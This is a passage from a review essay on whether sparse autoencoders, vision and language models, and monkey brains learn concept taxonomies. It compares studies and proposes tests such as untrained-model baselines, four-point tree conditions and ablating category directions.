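In Gemma 2-2B, Muchane and colleagues also found that their design showed less absorption than a standard autoencoder on the first-letter test and had fewer duplicate features for different languages. When they compared the eight most active features for an English sentence and its French translation, the two sets differed by an average of 8.4 features out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for the standard design. Both results suggest that the upper features are more general, but neither shows whether the lower features represent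 subtypes of what the upper ones represent.

For that, Muchane and colleagues rely on selected examples, and many of these aren't taxonomic. A "marriage" feature has "divorce" and "engagement" below it, an "airports" feature has "airport size", and "Bay Area" has "Stanford". A divorce is not a kind of marriage, and Stanford is a place within the Bay Area. Grouping related topics this way is useful for interpreting a model, but it is not class inclusion.

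Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested this design and five others on image activations from three models. For the designs without an explicit tree, they treated one feature as the parent of another if it usually fired on the photographs that activated the other. They then checked, among other things, whether children were more specific than their parents, judging specificity by how closely the photographs that activated a feature resembled one another.

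A plain Top-K autoencoder did reasonably well. About a third of its features joined the graph, children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar. In Muchane's design, children were almost never more specific than their parents, and Grandien and colleagues conclude that the imposed hierarchy "lacks semantic meaning". Muchane and colleagues had developed the design on text, so the result may not carry over to language models. But it shows that an autoencoder can satisfy every structural rule of a hierarchy even when the meanings of its features don't form one.

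Even the plain autoencoder's hierarchy was incomplete. Parents often fired without any of their children. When both fired, the parent tended to be weaker the stronger the child was, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. A test that only records whether a feature is active would not detect this.

Another reason firing rules are too weak is that a feature active on nearly every input will count as the parent of almost any other. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes a design by Cao and others that adds a condition on reconstruction, because they argue that a parent firing whenever its child does is not enough to establish a semantic hierarchy.

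The number of levels also depended on the autoencoder's design. On the same activations from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the deepest branch had two levels in one design and an average of nearly six over three runs in another. These graphs therefore don't show how many levels CLIP itself has.

### Separating the model from the tool

Feature trees are good for finding groupings that nobody thought to look for. One tree from CLIP put swimming pools and billiard tables under a single feature for "pool". They look nothing alike, so Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to the captions in CLIP's training data. A researcher who started from WordNet would probably have missed it. It is harder to establish whether a whole tree reflects how the model itself organises concepts, but three checks would help.

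The first test is to vary the dictionary's size and sparsity. If a model groups breeds under "dog", the same breeds should stay together in small and large dictionaries, even if the larger one has no "dog" feature and the grouping is visible only in the directions of the breed features. In the hue example, the borders between colours would probably move, because the circle has no natural divisions.

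Researchers should also retrain the autoencoder from different random starting weights and compare which concepts share a parent. Grandien and colleagues found that the number of features and links in their graphs hardly changed over three runs. This is reassuring, but graphs with the same number of features and links can still group concepts differently.

Finally, the same procedure should be run on an untrained copy of the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features can score well on common measures of interpretability even when the model has learned nothing. Other measures do detect training. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compared autoencoders for a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, with autoencoders for a randomly initialised copy. At all ten layers tested, the trained model's features were spread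 less evenly over the available dimensions than the random copy's, which were spread almost evenly. The study compared only one pair of models and did not measure hierarchy, but the same design would work for trees.

A tree that appears equally clearly in the untrained copy must come from the inputs or the autoencoder. If the tree appears only in the trained model and passes the other two checks, that is good evidence that the model learned a hierarchy. A missing tree is harder to interpret, because absorption can remove the links between features while leaving the model's own categories intact. Researchers then have to measure the distances between concepts in the original activations.

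## Vision models, language models and brains compared

Even if several models pass these checks and each has a real hierarchy, one might group dolphins with sharks while another groups them with cows. That would count against the claim that all systems arrive at the same hierarchy. Testing that claim requires comparing systems directly.

Vision and language models are useful to compare because vision models learn from how things look and language models learn from what people write about them. Dolphins, for example, should be closer to sharks in a vision model than in a language model, because photographs of both show fins, smooth grey bodies and water. Writers describe dolphins as breathing air and nursing their calves, and textbooks classify them as mammals.

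However, dolphins also appear in text alongside oceans, sharks and fishing nets, which makes the prediction less clear-cut. Llama 3.1 8B learned only from text, but in the tests by Sakata and colleagues it grouped dolphins with fish, the mistake one would expect from a vision model.

### Trees from image-text models

An image-text model such as CLIP has one encoder for pictures and another for text. Training moves the vector for each photograph towards the vector for its caption, so both encoders learn from the same pairs and place their vectors in the same space. If pictures and text lead to the same hierarchy of concepts in any model, they should do so in this kind.

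Alper and Averbuch-Elor found in 2024 that vision-language models encode hierarchies that researchers supply in advance. Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, instead extracted a tree from each of 13 models. They represented each class by the average vector of its photographs, its text descriptions, or both. They then clustered these averages hierarchically and named each parent node after a WordNet entry with a similar text vector.

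For the SigLIP model, the tree built from photographs of ten classes paired "bird" with "deer", although "horse" was also one of the classes. The method named their parent "avifaunal", which means "relating to birds". Backgrounds may explain the pairing, since people photograph both birds and deer among grass and trees.

To compare the trees with human ones, the researchers used three ontologies, which are formal catalogues of concepts and their relations. They placed each parent at the narrowest ontology category that contains all the classes below it. Each step from a parent to a child then scores

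min(1, 2/δ)

where δ is the number of levels between the two in the ontology, or zero if the ontology has no path down from one to the other. A step from "animal" to "canine" skips "mammal", so δ is 2 and the score is 1. A step that covers six levels scores 1/3. The average over all steps is the tree's consistency with the ontology.

Trees from text were slightly more consistent than trees from images, by 0.015 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.032. For a collection of 200 bird species, however, consistency with one ontology, Yago, was higher for images (0.87) than for text (0.82). Images were also much better for telling classes apart, with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 52% for text.

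Schwalbe and colleagues also compared each model's image tree with its text tree. They divided the number of changes needed to turn one into the other by the number needed to delete the first and build the second from nothing. The averages for the 13 models ranged from 0.56 to 0.65. Two random trees with 1,000 classes score about 0.54, so by this measure a model's image and text trees are no more alike than random trees.

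That is hard to reconcile with consistency scores that mostly lie between 0.7 and 0.9 for both kinds of tree. The consistency score is probably too lenient, because the parent of "bird" and "deer" becomes something like "vertebrate", from which the ontology has a short path down to each, so the odd pairing barely lowers the score. The edit count is probably too harsh, because clustering has to join five breeds of dog in some order, and two trees that agree on the group "dog" can differ at every join inside it. Neither number directly measures whether the encoders agree on the large branches.

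A binary tree may also be a poor summary of these models. In one test, each model classified photographs by starting at the top of its tree and repeatedly choosing the closer branch. With ten classes, this method was right 82% of the time, compared with 87% when the model chose directly among the classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it was right only 18% of the time, compared with 68% for direct choice.

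Schwalbe and colleagues report a trade-off between accuracy and consistency with human ontologies, with correlations of −0.46, −0.22 and −0.30. Differences between image collections could produce much of this correlation, which makes it weaker evidence against the view that better learners have better taxonomies. The 156 experiments combine four collections. Average accuracy was low and consistency was high on the bird collection, while the ten-class collection had the reverse. Across whole models, accuracy was a poor predictor of consistency.

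*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) tested whether training on images changes the taxonomy that a language model learned from text. It compared language models with counterparts that had also learned from images, using Park's whitened word vectors and comparing their similarities with distances in WordNet. As the title indicates, the extra training helped models use their taxonomic knowledge without changing it much. If so, the taxonomy learned from text is fairly robust, though the study compared word vectors at a model's output, which may be where images are least likely to make a difference.

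### Neighbours in pictures and captions

Much of the debate about agreement between systems concerns the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola introduced in 2024. They proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Their evidence was that the representations in better language models more closely matched those in vision models.

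The usual measure takes *N* photographs with captions. For each photograph, it finds the *k* most similar photographs according to the vision model. For the matching caption, it finds the *k* most similar captions according to the language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

score = (1/N) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, chance gives a score of about 0.01.

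*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports this score for every pair of layers in several models. Using captions from Wikipedia, the best match between the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B was 0.143, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Two vision models reached 0.538, and two language models about 0.5. With cleaner captions that people had written to describe the photographs, agreement between vision and language rose above 0.3, which was higher than between the two encoders of CLIP, which had trained on matching pictures and captions.

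Vision and language models have far more in common than chance would produce, but far less than two models of the same kind do. Nearly all of what they share fits into about 100 dimensions, whereas the language models' activations have between 1,536 and 5,120.

The link between agreement and capability is less secure. Koepke and colleagues reported that the original trend does not continue in newer language models, but Herbst and colleagues found that this depends on the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and agreement with DINOv3 was 0.66 for detailed captions, 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions and 0.26 for a set of short synthetic ones. Scores on a test of mathematical reasoning did not correlate significantly with agreement.

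This measure has two drawbacks for comparing taxonomies. A caption describes a particular scene, so "a dog on a beach" may have "a child on a beach" as a neighbour in both models, and the models' agreement would have nothing to do with kinds of animal. The measure also covers only the ten nearest items out of about a thousand, so two models could agree on all ten and still place dolphins on different major branches of the taxonomy.

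Gröger, Wen and Brbić raised a related objection in their "Aristotelian view" paper. Many similarity measures give higher scores to wider and deeper models even when the models have nothing in common. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), some of the apparent convergence may therefore come from the growing number of chance correlations. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, mainly the local neighbourhoods remained similar. If that is right, the evidence for convergence is stronger for closely related things at the bottom of the hierarchy than for the broad categories above them.

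Language models can score as similar even before they are trained. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared them using centred kernel alignment, which compares all the pairwise similarities in two models and equals 1 when they are proportional. Trained models scored 0.612, but randomly initialised ones scored 0.864. The paper concludes that a substantial part of the agreement comes from architecture. This result is a good reason to distrust a high score on its own, but it doesn't show that architecture produced the 0.612, because training can replace the similarities that a network starts with, and the new ones might come from the data.

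### Rotating words into an image classifier

Stronger evidence that the broad arrangement is shared comes from Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. They compared the directions inside models that make an output more likely. For a word with unembedding vector *u*, the direction at an earlier layer is

v = Jᵀu

where *J* records how much each number in the final layer changes, on average, when each number in the earlier layer changes slightly. Adding *v* to the activations at that layer pushes the model towards the word. In an image classifier, the weights for a class take the place of *u*.

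Across 207 pairs of language models from different families, the CKA between these sets of directions averaged 0.78 in late layers. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002. Architecture is unlikely to explain the similarity, because an untrained model has a random vector for each word, and two sets of random vectors would not place the same words close together.

Murphy and Brostow then looked for a rotation that would map one model's directions onto another's. A rotation leaves every length and angle unchanged, so if an exact one existed, clustering by angle would give the two models identical dendrograms. No rotation could match all three words if one model had "dolphin" closer to "shark" and the other had it closer to "cow".

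The most relevant test used 19 image classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels without any text. The researchers fitted a rotation from a language model to a classifier on almost 600 class names and tested it on 120 others. To make the test harder, they excluded the test classes' neighbours in WordNet from the fit. When they rotated a word's direction into the classifier and added it to the activations for a photograph, the classifier's score for that class rose more than its scores for almost all the other classes. The method also worked from classifier to language model.

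This would have been impossible if the classifiers spaced their classes equally, as happens after neural collapse. A new class would then have the same relation to every class in the fit, leaving no way to place it. These classifiers must therefore have kept unequal distances between classes, at least in the layer tested, which was about three-quarters of the way through. Those distances must also partly match the ones that a language model learns from text. Because the fit excluded close relatives, the match probably extends beyond the lowest branches.

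However, the rotation is only approximate, and steering can work even when a direction is somewhat inaccurate. A direction for "dolphin" can raise the dolphin score above almost everything else while being somewhat too close to "shark". The test therefore shows that much of the arrangement is shared, but not which branches differ.

### Neurons shared by a category and its members

Comparing whole spaces doesn't show which concepts each neuron responds to. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) looked for "expert neurons" in Pythia models. A neuron is an expert on "dog" if its activation alone separates 400 sentences about dogs from 1,000 others with an average precision above 0.5. A neuron that responded at random would score about 0.29.

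The first test was whether concepts that people consider similar share experts. In the largest model, the overlap between two concepts' experts correlated with people's similarity ratings at 0.79, close to the 0.84 correlation between people. The similarity between single-word vectors from the last hidden layer never correlated with people's ratings at more than 0.25.

They then took ten categories with four members each and found the neurons that were experts on all four members. For "animal", these were the experts shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah". The table gives the percentage of these neurons that were also experts on the category itself, for four of the ten categories. One control replaced the category's members with randomly chosen ones, and the other replaced them with the members of a different category, such as four kinds of clothing for "animal".

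| Parent | Its own members | Random members | Another category's members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 32.3 | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| Animal | 42.5 | 0.6 | 8.3 |
| Vehicle | 73.6 | 6.1 | 14.6 |
| Sport | 75.8 | 9.2 | 12.7 |

Another category's members make a good control because they are also related to one another, so the control shows that the link between "animal" and its own members is specific. HINT found similar sharing in image classifiers, where one neuron contributed to several levels of the taxonomy, but it had no such control.

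The result doesn't distinguish a parent from any other closely related word. A language model wrote the sentences, and half of them were factual descriptions, so many of the sentences about dogs probably contained the word "animal". A neuron that detects that word would then be an expert on all five concepts. Testing "zoo" or "vet" in place of "animal" would help, because a dog isn't a kind of zoo or vet. Fedzechkina and colleagues also found that members usually shared more experts with one another than with their parent. For example, "bicycle" overlapped more with "motorcycle" than with "vehicle". Similarity of use is enough to explain this, without class inclusion. The researchers didn't activate or silence the shared neurons, so it is also unknown whether the model uses them to treat dogs as animals.

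### Archetypes, topics and languages

Neurons can also follow an arrangement that isn't a taxonomy. In *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, Nordfors (2026) studied "archetypes", patterns of relations that recur in many subjects. For instance, both an ecosystem and a parliament can reach a tipping point. He mapped the neurons of 30 language models by how much each responds to archetypes, topics and languages. He reports that in all of them, language neurons are most prominent in the outer layers, archetype neurons in the middle, and topic neurons in between. In Gemma 4 models, which also take in images and sound, the pattern appeared only in the first layers.

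This arrangement is more like a table than a tree. A text about a collapsing ecosystem belongs in the row for tipping points and the column for ecology. A tree would have to divide texts by one of these and then repeat the other under every branch. The same model could still have a taxonomy within its topics, with "ecology" under "biology". The table therefore doesn't refute the claim that models form hierarchies, but it suggests that a taxonomy describes only part of how they organise concepts.

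To test whether archetypes and topics are separate, Nordfors silenced about 4% of the neurons in Qwen3.8-27B and asked the model to name the pattern and the subject of a text. With the neurons for "tipping point" silenced, the model usually failed to name that pattern. In the published examples, it still named the subject, and when the neurons for the subject were silenced instead, it named the pattern but not the subject. Silencing the same number of random neurons changed neither answer.

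The evidence is weaker than these examples suggest. Nordfors chose them from a larger set, and he says it was less common for the topic to survive when he silenced an archetype. He also doesn't explain how he made the maps, and fitted only the three groups he reports. In one example he counts as a success, the silenced model described a passage about ecological collapse as "Ecological Nonsense" and its pattern as the Dunning-Kruger effect. The subject survived in a sense, but the model seems to have lost more than one archetype. His suggestion that this arrangement is the mechanism of a language model's intelligence goes well beyond what the tests support.

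### Two models of code

Two systems can agree about concepts and still organise them differently internally. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) examined agreement and organisation separately by comparing Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B on Python and Rust. Programming languages suit this purpose because their grammar supplies a fixed list of concepts, of which Wilam tested 58 from Python and 57 from Rust.

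For a concept such as a "for" loop, he wrote prompts that used it in many ways and recorded the set *A* of neurons active in all of them. Other prompts contained the word "for" in comments or variable names, where it doesn't start a loop, and gave a set *B*. The share of neurons specific to the concept is then

|A \ B| / |A|

where A \ B means the neurons in *A* that are not in *B*. If 200 neurons respond to the loop and 150 of them also respond to the bare word, the share is 0.25.

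Largely the same concepts had the highest shares in Qwen and DeepSeek, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But in both programming languages, the share peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. The number of active neurons also grew differently across layers in the two models.

Wilam concludes that universality holds for content but not for organisation. He compared only two models, so he can't say whether architecture, training data or something else caused the differences. His measure of content also doesn't capture hierarchy, since two models could give "for" and "while" equally large shares but group them with different concepts. The study's main lesson for hierarchies is that a researcher who finds a tree in one layer of one model shouldn't expect it in the same layer of another, and that its absence there wouldn't show that the second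 model has no tree.

### Vision models and monkeys

Brains are a more distant comparison because they differ from artificial networks in both how they learn and what they learn from. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 162 vision models with one another, then with recordings from monkeys and judgements by people. The study used 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object.

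For each model, they calculated the similarity of every pair of photographs and collected the results in a table *S*. They then looked for a table *W*, with one row per photograph and 50 columns of numbers that are never negative, such that

S ≈ WWᵀ

Each column is a dimension. One might have high values for photographs of animals and another for photographs of food, and photographs with high values on the same dimensions are counted as similar. The researchers matched the dimensions of every pair of models and gave each dimension a universality score, which is near 1 if the dimension recurs in every model and near 0 if it recurs no more than expected by chance.

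The most widely shared dimension scored 0.54, well short of the maximum of about 0.84, which is how closely repeated analyses of the same model agreed. Untrained networks scored close to zero, unlike the untrained language models, which agreed closely by CKA. People who looked at the photographs for each dimension judged that 80% of the most universal dimensions reflected a shared meaning, with or without a shared appearance. They found no pattern in 78% of the least universal ones.

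Models with more universal dimensions also predicted brain activity better. The activity was recorded from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region that responds to objects. The correlation between a model's average universality and its accuracy in predicting this activity was 0.74. Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted the recordings better than the other half did.

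A test with people gave a similar result. Participants saw three photographs at a time and chose the odd one out. The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted their choice 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. Eight of nine models also became more universal after other researchers trained them further to match human judgements.

Macaques don't learn from words, so language can't explain their part in this agreement. But systems can agree on categories without sharing a hierarchy. Mahner and colleagues say that their method can't recover features that encode concepts at several levels of abstraction. It could find one dimension for animals and another for food, but a list of such categories is flat. The less universal dimensions also contributed as much to each model's similarities as the universal ones did. A dendrogram drawn from all of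 a model's similarities would therefore mix shared structure with structure specific to that model.

Apparent categories in the brain may also reflect differences in shape. Animals have eyes, limbs and rounded outlines, and tools mostly don't. Cells that respond to these shapes would separate animals from tools without representing either category. Photographs of animal-shaped toys and of animals that look like objects would help to separate the effects of appearance from those of category. Mahner and colleagues showed that their correlations remain after they account for how strongly each model groups photographs by object category, but this does not control for shape.

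Both evolution and learning shape an adult brain. If a monkey's cortex separates faces or animals from other things partly because of inherited wiring, that separation is weak evidence of what learning alone would produce. Studying very young infants would only partly separate the two influences, because even a young baby has already seen many faces.

### Different needs, different categories

Mahner and colleagues think the shared dimensions may reflect the visual world itself. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. In biology, an organism's "Umwelt" is the world as it perceives it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, but it doesn't see red. Bosch and colleagues propose that systems have similar representations to the extent that they share constraints, such as senses, goals, surroundings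 and energy supply. Differences between systems need not be errors, because each may have found a good solution to its own problems.

The right place for a dolphin in a taxonomy therefore depends on what the system needs to do. A fishing crew that wants to know what its nets might catch has reason to group dolphins with tuna, while a vet treating a dolphin's lungs has reason to group them with cows. More data wouldn't necessarily lead either to adopt the other's grouping.

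Bosch and colleagues base their case on existing findings. Species differ in systematic ways that suit how they live, and so do people, whose visual cortex changes when they learn to read. Networks trained to recognise dog breeds detect different features from those trained to find tumours. By contrast, the models in most studies of convergence have much in common. People took the photographs, chose the categories and designed the training tasks around human needs. Such models may agree with one another and with human brains because they all occupy roughly the same niche.

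Some of Mahner's own results support this. Changing the architecture or the size of the training set had no statistically significant effect on universality, but most of the models compared had learned from broad collections of everyday photographs. Larger changes in what a network learned did affect universality. Among 25 networks with the same design and training images but different tasks, those that classified objects or scenes were the most universal, but every task group averaged between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set of models. A network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while similar networks trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

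A defender of the Umwelt hypothesis could explain any agreement or disagreement between two systems after the fact, because any two systems share some constraints and differ in others. To be testable, the hypothesis has to predict which systems will group together before anyone measures them. Bosch and colleagues suggest training models on senses and surroundings far from human ones, such as smell or echolocation, to find where the agreement stops. They also accept that some representations may be common to all animals, such as those for solid objects that block the way, so they disagree with the Platonic hypothesis mostly about how much is shared and why.

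## What would count as support or refutation

Testing claims about hierarchy, like the Umwelt hypothesis, requires predictions made before measurement and a measure that, unlike clustering, can find no hierarchy.

### Measuring a tree without assuming one

Four items are enough for a test. They can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and each way gives a sum of the distances within the two pairs. *Learning phylogenetic trees as hyperbolic point configurations* (2021) explains the four-point condition, which says that a table of distances fits a tree exactly if the two largest of these sums are equal for every four items.

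Suppose a dog and a cat are 2 apart, a rose and a tulip are 2 apart, and each animal is 4 from each plant. Pairing the dog with the cat and the rose with the tulip gives 2 + 2 = 4. The other two pairings each give 4 + 4 = 8. The two larger sums are equal, so the condition holds. They are equal because each adds two distances between an animal and a plant, and every path between an animal and a plant uses the same branch.

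If the four seasons are placed on a ring, with neighbours 1 apart and opposites 2 apart, the sums are 2, 2 and 4, so no tree fits. Clustering would still produce one. Using the average distance between members of two clusters, it might join spring to summer at a height of 1, autumn to winter at 1, and the two pairs at 1.5. The dendrogram would have the same shape as the one for the animals and plants.

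Delta-hyperbolicity turns the condition into a score:

δ = (largest sum − middle sum) / 2

δ is 0 for the animals and plants and 1 for the seasons. Because δ doubles when every distance doubles, researchers usually divide it by the largest distance in the set. *Learning Structured Representations with Hyperbolic Embeddings* (2024) uses 2δ divided by that distance, which runs from 0 for a perfect tree to 1 for the least tree-like result possible. The seasons score 1.

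A score of 0 is less impressive than it sounds, and two further checks help to show why. Half the gap between the middle and smallest sums is the length of the inner branch that separates one pair from the other. Also, if all the leaves of a taxonomy are equally far from its root, the two largest distances among any three items are equal. This is the three-point condition. The table applies these checks to the two examples, to the four cups of tea at 50, 51, 52.1 and 53.3 degrees, and to four classes that are all 2 apart:

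| | Three sums | Four-point condition | Three-point condition | Inner branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat, rose, tulip | 4, 8, 8 | holds | holds | 2 |
| Four seasons | 2, 2, 4 | fails | fails | 0 |
| Four cups of tea | 2.2, 4.4, 4.4 | holds | fails | 1.1 |
| Four equally spaced classes | 4, 4, 4 | holds | holds | 0 |

The cups of tea satisfy the four-point condition because a line is a tree without side branches. The equally spaced classes, which neural collapse produces, satisfy both conditions because a star is also a tree. Only the animals and plants satisfy both conditions and have an inner branch. A network could therefore have a perfect δ without having a taxonomy.

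### When random points look like a tree

Random points in a space with many dimensions are almost equally far apart. Gilbert and Yim (2024) show in *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average* that δ approaches 0 for points drawn from a Gaussian distribution as the number of dimensions grows. They warn that a researcher could easily mistake such points for a sample from a hyperbolic space, a curved space well suited to representing trees.

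Murtagh (2008), in *The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data*, measured the same effect by sampling triangles from sets of 100 random points and counting how many satisfied the three-point condition to within two degrees. Among Gaussian points, 13% did in 20 dimensions, 80% in 2,000 dimensions (roughly the size of Gemma-2B's activations), and 98% in 20,000.

Nearly all of these triangles were equilateral, so they showed no grouping. When Murtagh used two separate clusters in 20,000 dimensions instead, 74% of the triangles had two long sides and a short one, and 22% were equilateral. Reporting the two kinds of triangle separately therefore distinguishes real groups from the effect of many dimensions, as does comparing the data with random points in the same number of dimensions.

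The result also depends on whether researchers report the worst δ in the set or the average. Four unusual items can determine the worst value. The average is less sensitive to them, but Gilbert and Yim prove that it can be close to 0 even in networks that are far from tree-like by other standard definitions. Those definitions agree, up to a constant factor, in the worst case.

The choice of distance can also make data look tree-like. In *A Hyperbolic Perspective on Hierarchical Structure in Object-Centric Scene Representations* (2026), vectors for the objects in videos looked more tree-like under a hyperbolic distance than under a Euclidean one, although nobody had trained the models to represent a hierarchy. Rounding can have a similar effect. *Fast, Linear Time, m-Adic Hierarchical Clustering for Search and Retrieval* (2011) describes a test on 20,000 chemicals in which keeping only one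 digit of each number made the data look highly tree-like. Most of the triangles formed by three chemicals became equilateral, and only 2 of the 2,000 sampled had a short base, compared with 1,062 when two digits were kept.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, computed δ for ten language models. Their results provide little evidence about taxonomies, because they measured distances between the tokens of a prompt, not between concepts. They tested only one untrained network, and many of their reported values are higher than their printed formula allows.

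Another common measure, the cophenetic correlation, starts from a dendrogram. The height at which the diagram first joins two items is their cophenetic distance, and the measure is the correlation between these heights and the original distances. It is 1 for the animals and plants and 0.5 for the seasons. Even 0.5 is too high for data with no tree, and it arises because the algorithm built the dendrogram to follow those distances. A single division can also produce a high value. Two distant clumps of points would score close to 1 even if neither had any internal structure.

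### Rivals to the tree

A poor fit to a tree is more informative if something else fits better. Kemp and Tenenbaum (2008), in *The discovery of structural form*, devised a method for choosing among forms such as trees, rings, chains, grids and separate clusters. If *D* is the data, *F* a form and *S* a particular structure of that form, such as one specific tree, the method looks for the combination with the highest probability:

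P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) · P(S | F) · P(F)

The method compares structures on three factors, which are how well the structure fits the data, how simple it is, and how plausible its form was to begin with. Simplicity matters because a more complicated structure is one of many, and so has a lower probability. The best form was a tree for animal species, a ring for colours, a chain for the votes of Supreme Court justices, and separate clusters for friendships among prisoners.

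This method is a better test than a dendrogram because it can select a form other than a tree. But Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2018) point out in *The emergence of organizing structure in conceptual representation* that it considers only the forms its users supply. If users leave out the ring, the method might select a tree for colours by default.

No measure based on distance can tell a two-by-two grid of crossed attributes from a ring of four items. Suppose the distance between two of the words "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" is the number of attributes, sex and royalty, on which they differ. Then "king" is 1 from "queen", 1 from "man" and 2 from "woman". The four seasons have the same distances when counted in steps around the year. Eight items are enough to separate the two structures, because each item on a ring has two nearest neighbours, while an item defined by three crossed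 two-valued attributes has three.

In another rival structure, a concept can have several parents, so that a dolphin belongs under both "mammal" and "sea animal". Zhang and colleagues arrange an autoencoder's features in a structure of this kind, called a concept lattice. Any table of inputs and features produces a lattice, so getting one proves little, as with a dendrogram. The lattice is a tree only if every pair of categories is either nested or has no members in common, and researchers can count how many pairs meet this condition.

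Topology can detect rings, because a circle has one loop and a tree has none. When David and Fomin put the weekdays in a new circular order in their prompts, the activations had a clear loop, and when they put the same days in a tree, the loop was gone. They also compared the arrangement of the activations with all 5,040 possible orders of the seven days, and the order in the prompt fitted best. However, the absence of a loop is not evidence for a tree, because a filled disc has no loop either.

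Networks trained on modular addition, which works like addition on a clock, can have activations that lie on a disc or a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), depending on their architecture. Neither shape is a tree. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) used a clock with 59 hours, on which 50 + 20 = 11, and studied hundreds of learned circuits in four kinds of network. In three kinds, including two with different forms of attention, the first-layer activations for the pairs of numbers lay on a disc. In the fourth, which received the two numbers side by side, they lay on a torus.

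### What each explanation predicts

If researchers find a tree in a network, it could come from the network's data, architecture or training objective, or from the measuring tool. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing one factor at a time, because the expected results differ. In the table, "shuffled data" means the same items and properties with the links between them reassigned at random, and a "changed objective" means a different task on the original data.

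| Source of the tree | Ring-structured data | Shuffled data | Untrained network | Shallow model | Changed objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | ring | no tree | no tree | tree | tree |
| Architecture | tree | tree | perhaps a tree | no tree, if depth is the cause | tree |
| Training objective | tree | tree | no tree | tree | no tree |
| Measuring tool | tree | tree | tree | tree | tree |

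The architecture row is uncertain for untrained networks because a design might favour trees only once training begins. The data row also has an exception, because a tree in an untrained vision model might come from the pixels. Measuring the tree in the raw photographs would show whether it does.

Language models arrange the months in a circle, which counts against the last three rows as complete explanations. The taxonomy in word2vec's vectors counts against the idea that a tree requires depth. The data row isn't right as it stands either, because neural collapse shows that a changed objective can remove a tree that the photographs support. The results best fit a combination in which the data supply the tree and the objective determines whether the network keeps it.

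A combined explanation is harder to refute because it is compatible with either the presence or absence of a tree on the same data. To make it testable, its defenders would have to predict which objectives preserve the tree, as Saxe and colleagues' theory does for deep linear networks.

### Disabling "animal"

None of these measurements shows that a network uses its tree. If it does, disabling whatever represents "animal" should impair its knowledge of all animals and leave plants alone. Disabling "mammal" should impair mammals but spare birds:

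| Disabled category | Mammals | Birds | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | impaired | impaired | spared |
| Mammal | impaired | spared | spared |
| Bird | spared | impaired | spared |

A network with separate mammal and bird categories but no animal category could produce the results in the last two rows. The result in the first row is the evidence for a higher level. To test for it fairly, researchers would find the "animal" direction using only mammals and fish, remove it from the activations, and ask the network about birds and insects. If the direction merely combined "mammal" and "fish", removing it would leave the answers about birds mostly unchanged.

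The answers to the questions should depend on being an animal, such as whether a robin breathes or needs food. If accuracy on these questions falls from 90% to 60%, and accuracy on similar questions about plants falls from 90% to 88%, the selective damage is 30 − 2 = 28 points. Researchers would compare this with the damage from removing a random direction of the same strength, and from removing one fitted to an arbitrary pair of classes, such as mammals and flowers. They should also ask unrelated questions, such as how to spell "robin". If those answers get worse too, the removal has damaged the network's representation of the words as well as the category.

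A negative result would be less decisive, because another layer might hold a second copy of the category. Disabling several layers at once would guard against this, but would also damage the system more generally.

Estimating the damage from gradients takes much less computation than disabling each part and running the network again. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared such estimates with the measured effects in five small transformers that had learned to match brackets. In three of the five, the correlation was negative, so the estimates tended to rank the parts in the wrong order. Although McCann worked alone and his networks were tiny, this is a good reason to measure the damage directly.

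No test of this kind seems to have been published for a taxonomy. David and Fomin's substitutions come close. They use 42 pairs of weekdays in each of two new circular orders, but a circle has no higher level to disable.

### How many independent cases there are

A universal claim also needs a varied sample. Nearly all the systems in this research learned by gradient descent from photographs that people took or text that people wrote, and researchers scored many of them against WordNet. Thirty language models that were trained on similar web text and all have a category of birds should count as closer to one observation than to thirty.

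Statistics offers a rough way to express this. If the results for *n* systems all correlate with one another at ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With thirty models and a correlation of 0.8, this is about 1.24. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above 1.25. The 0.8 is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure, but any high correlation has a similar effect.

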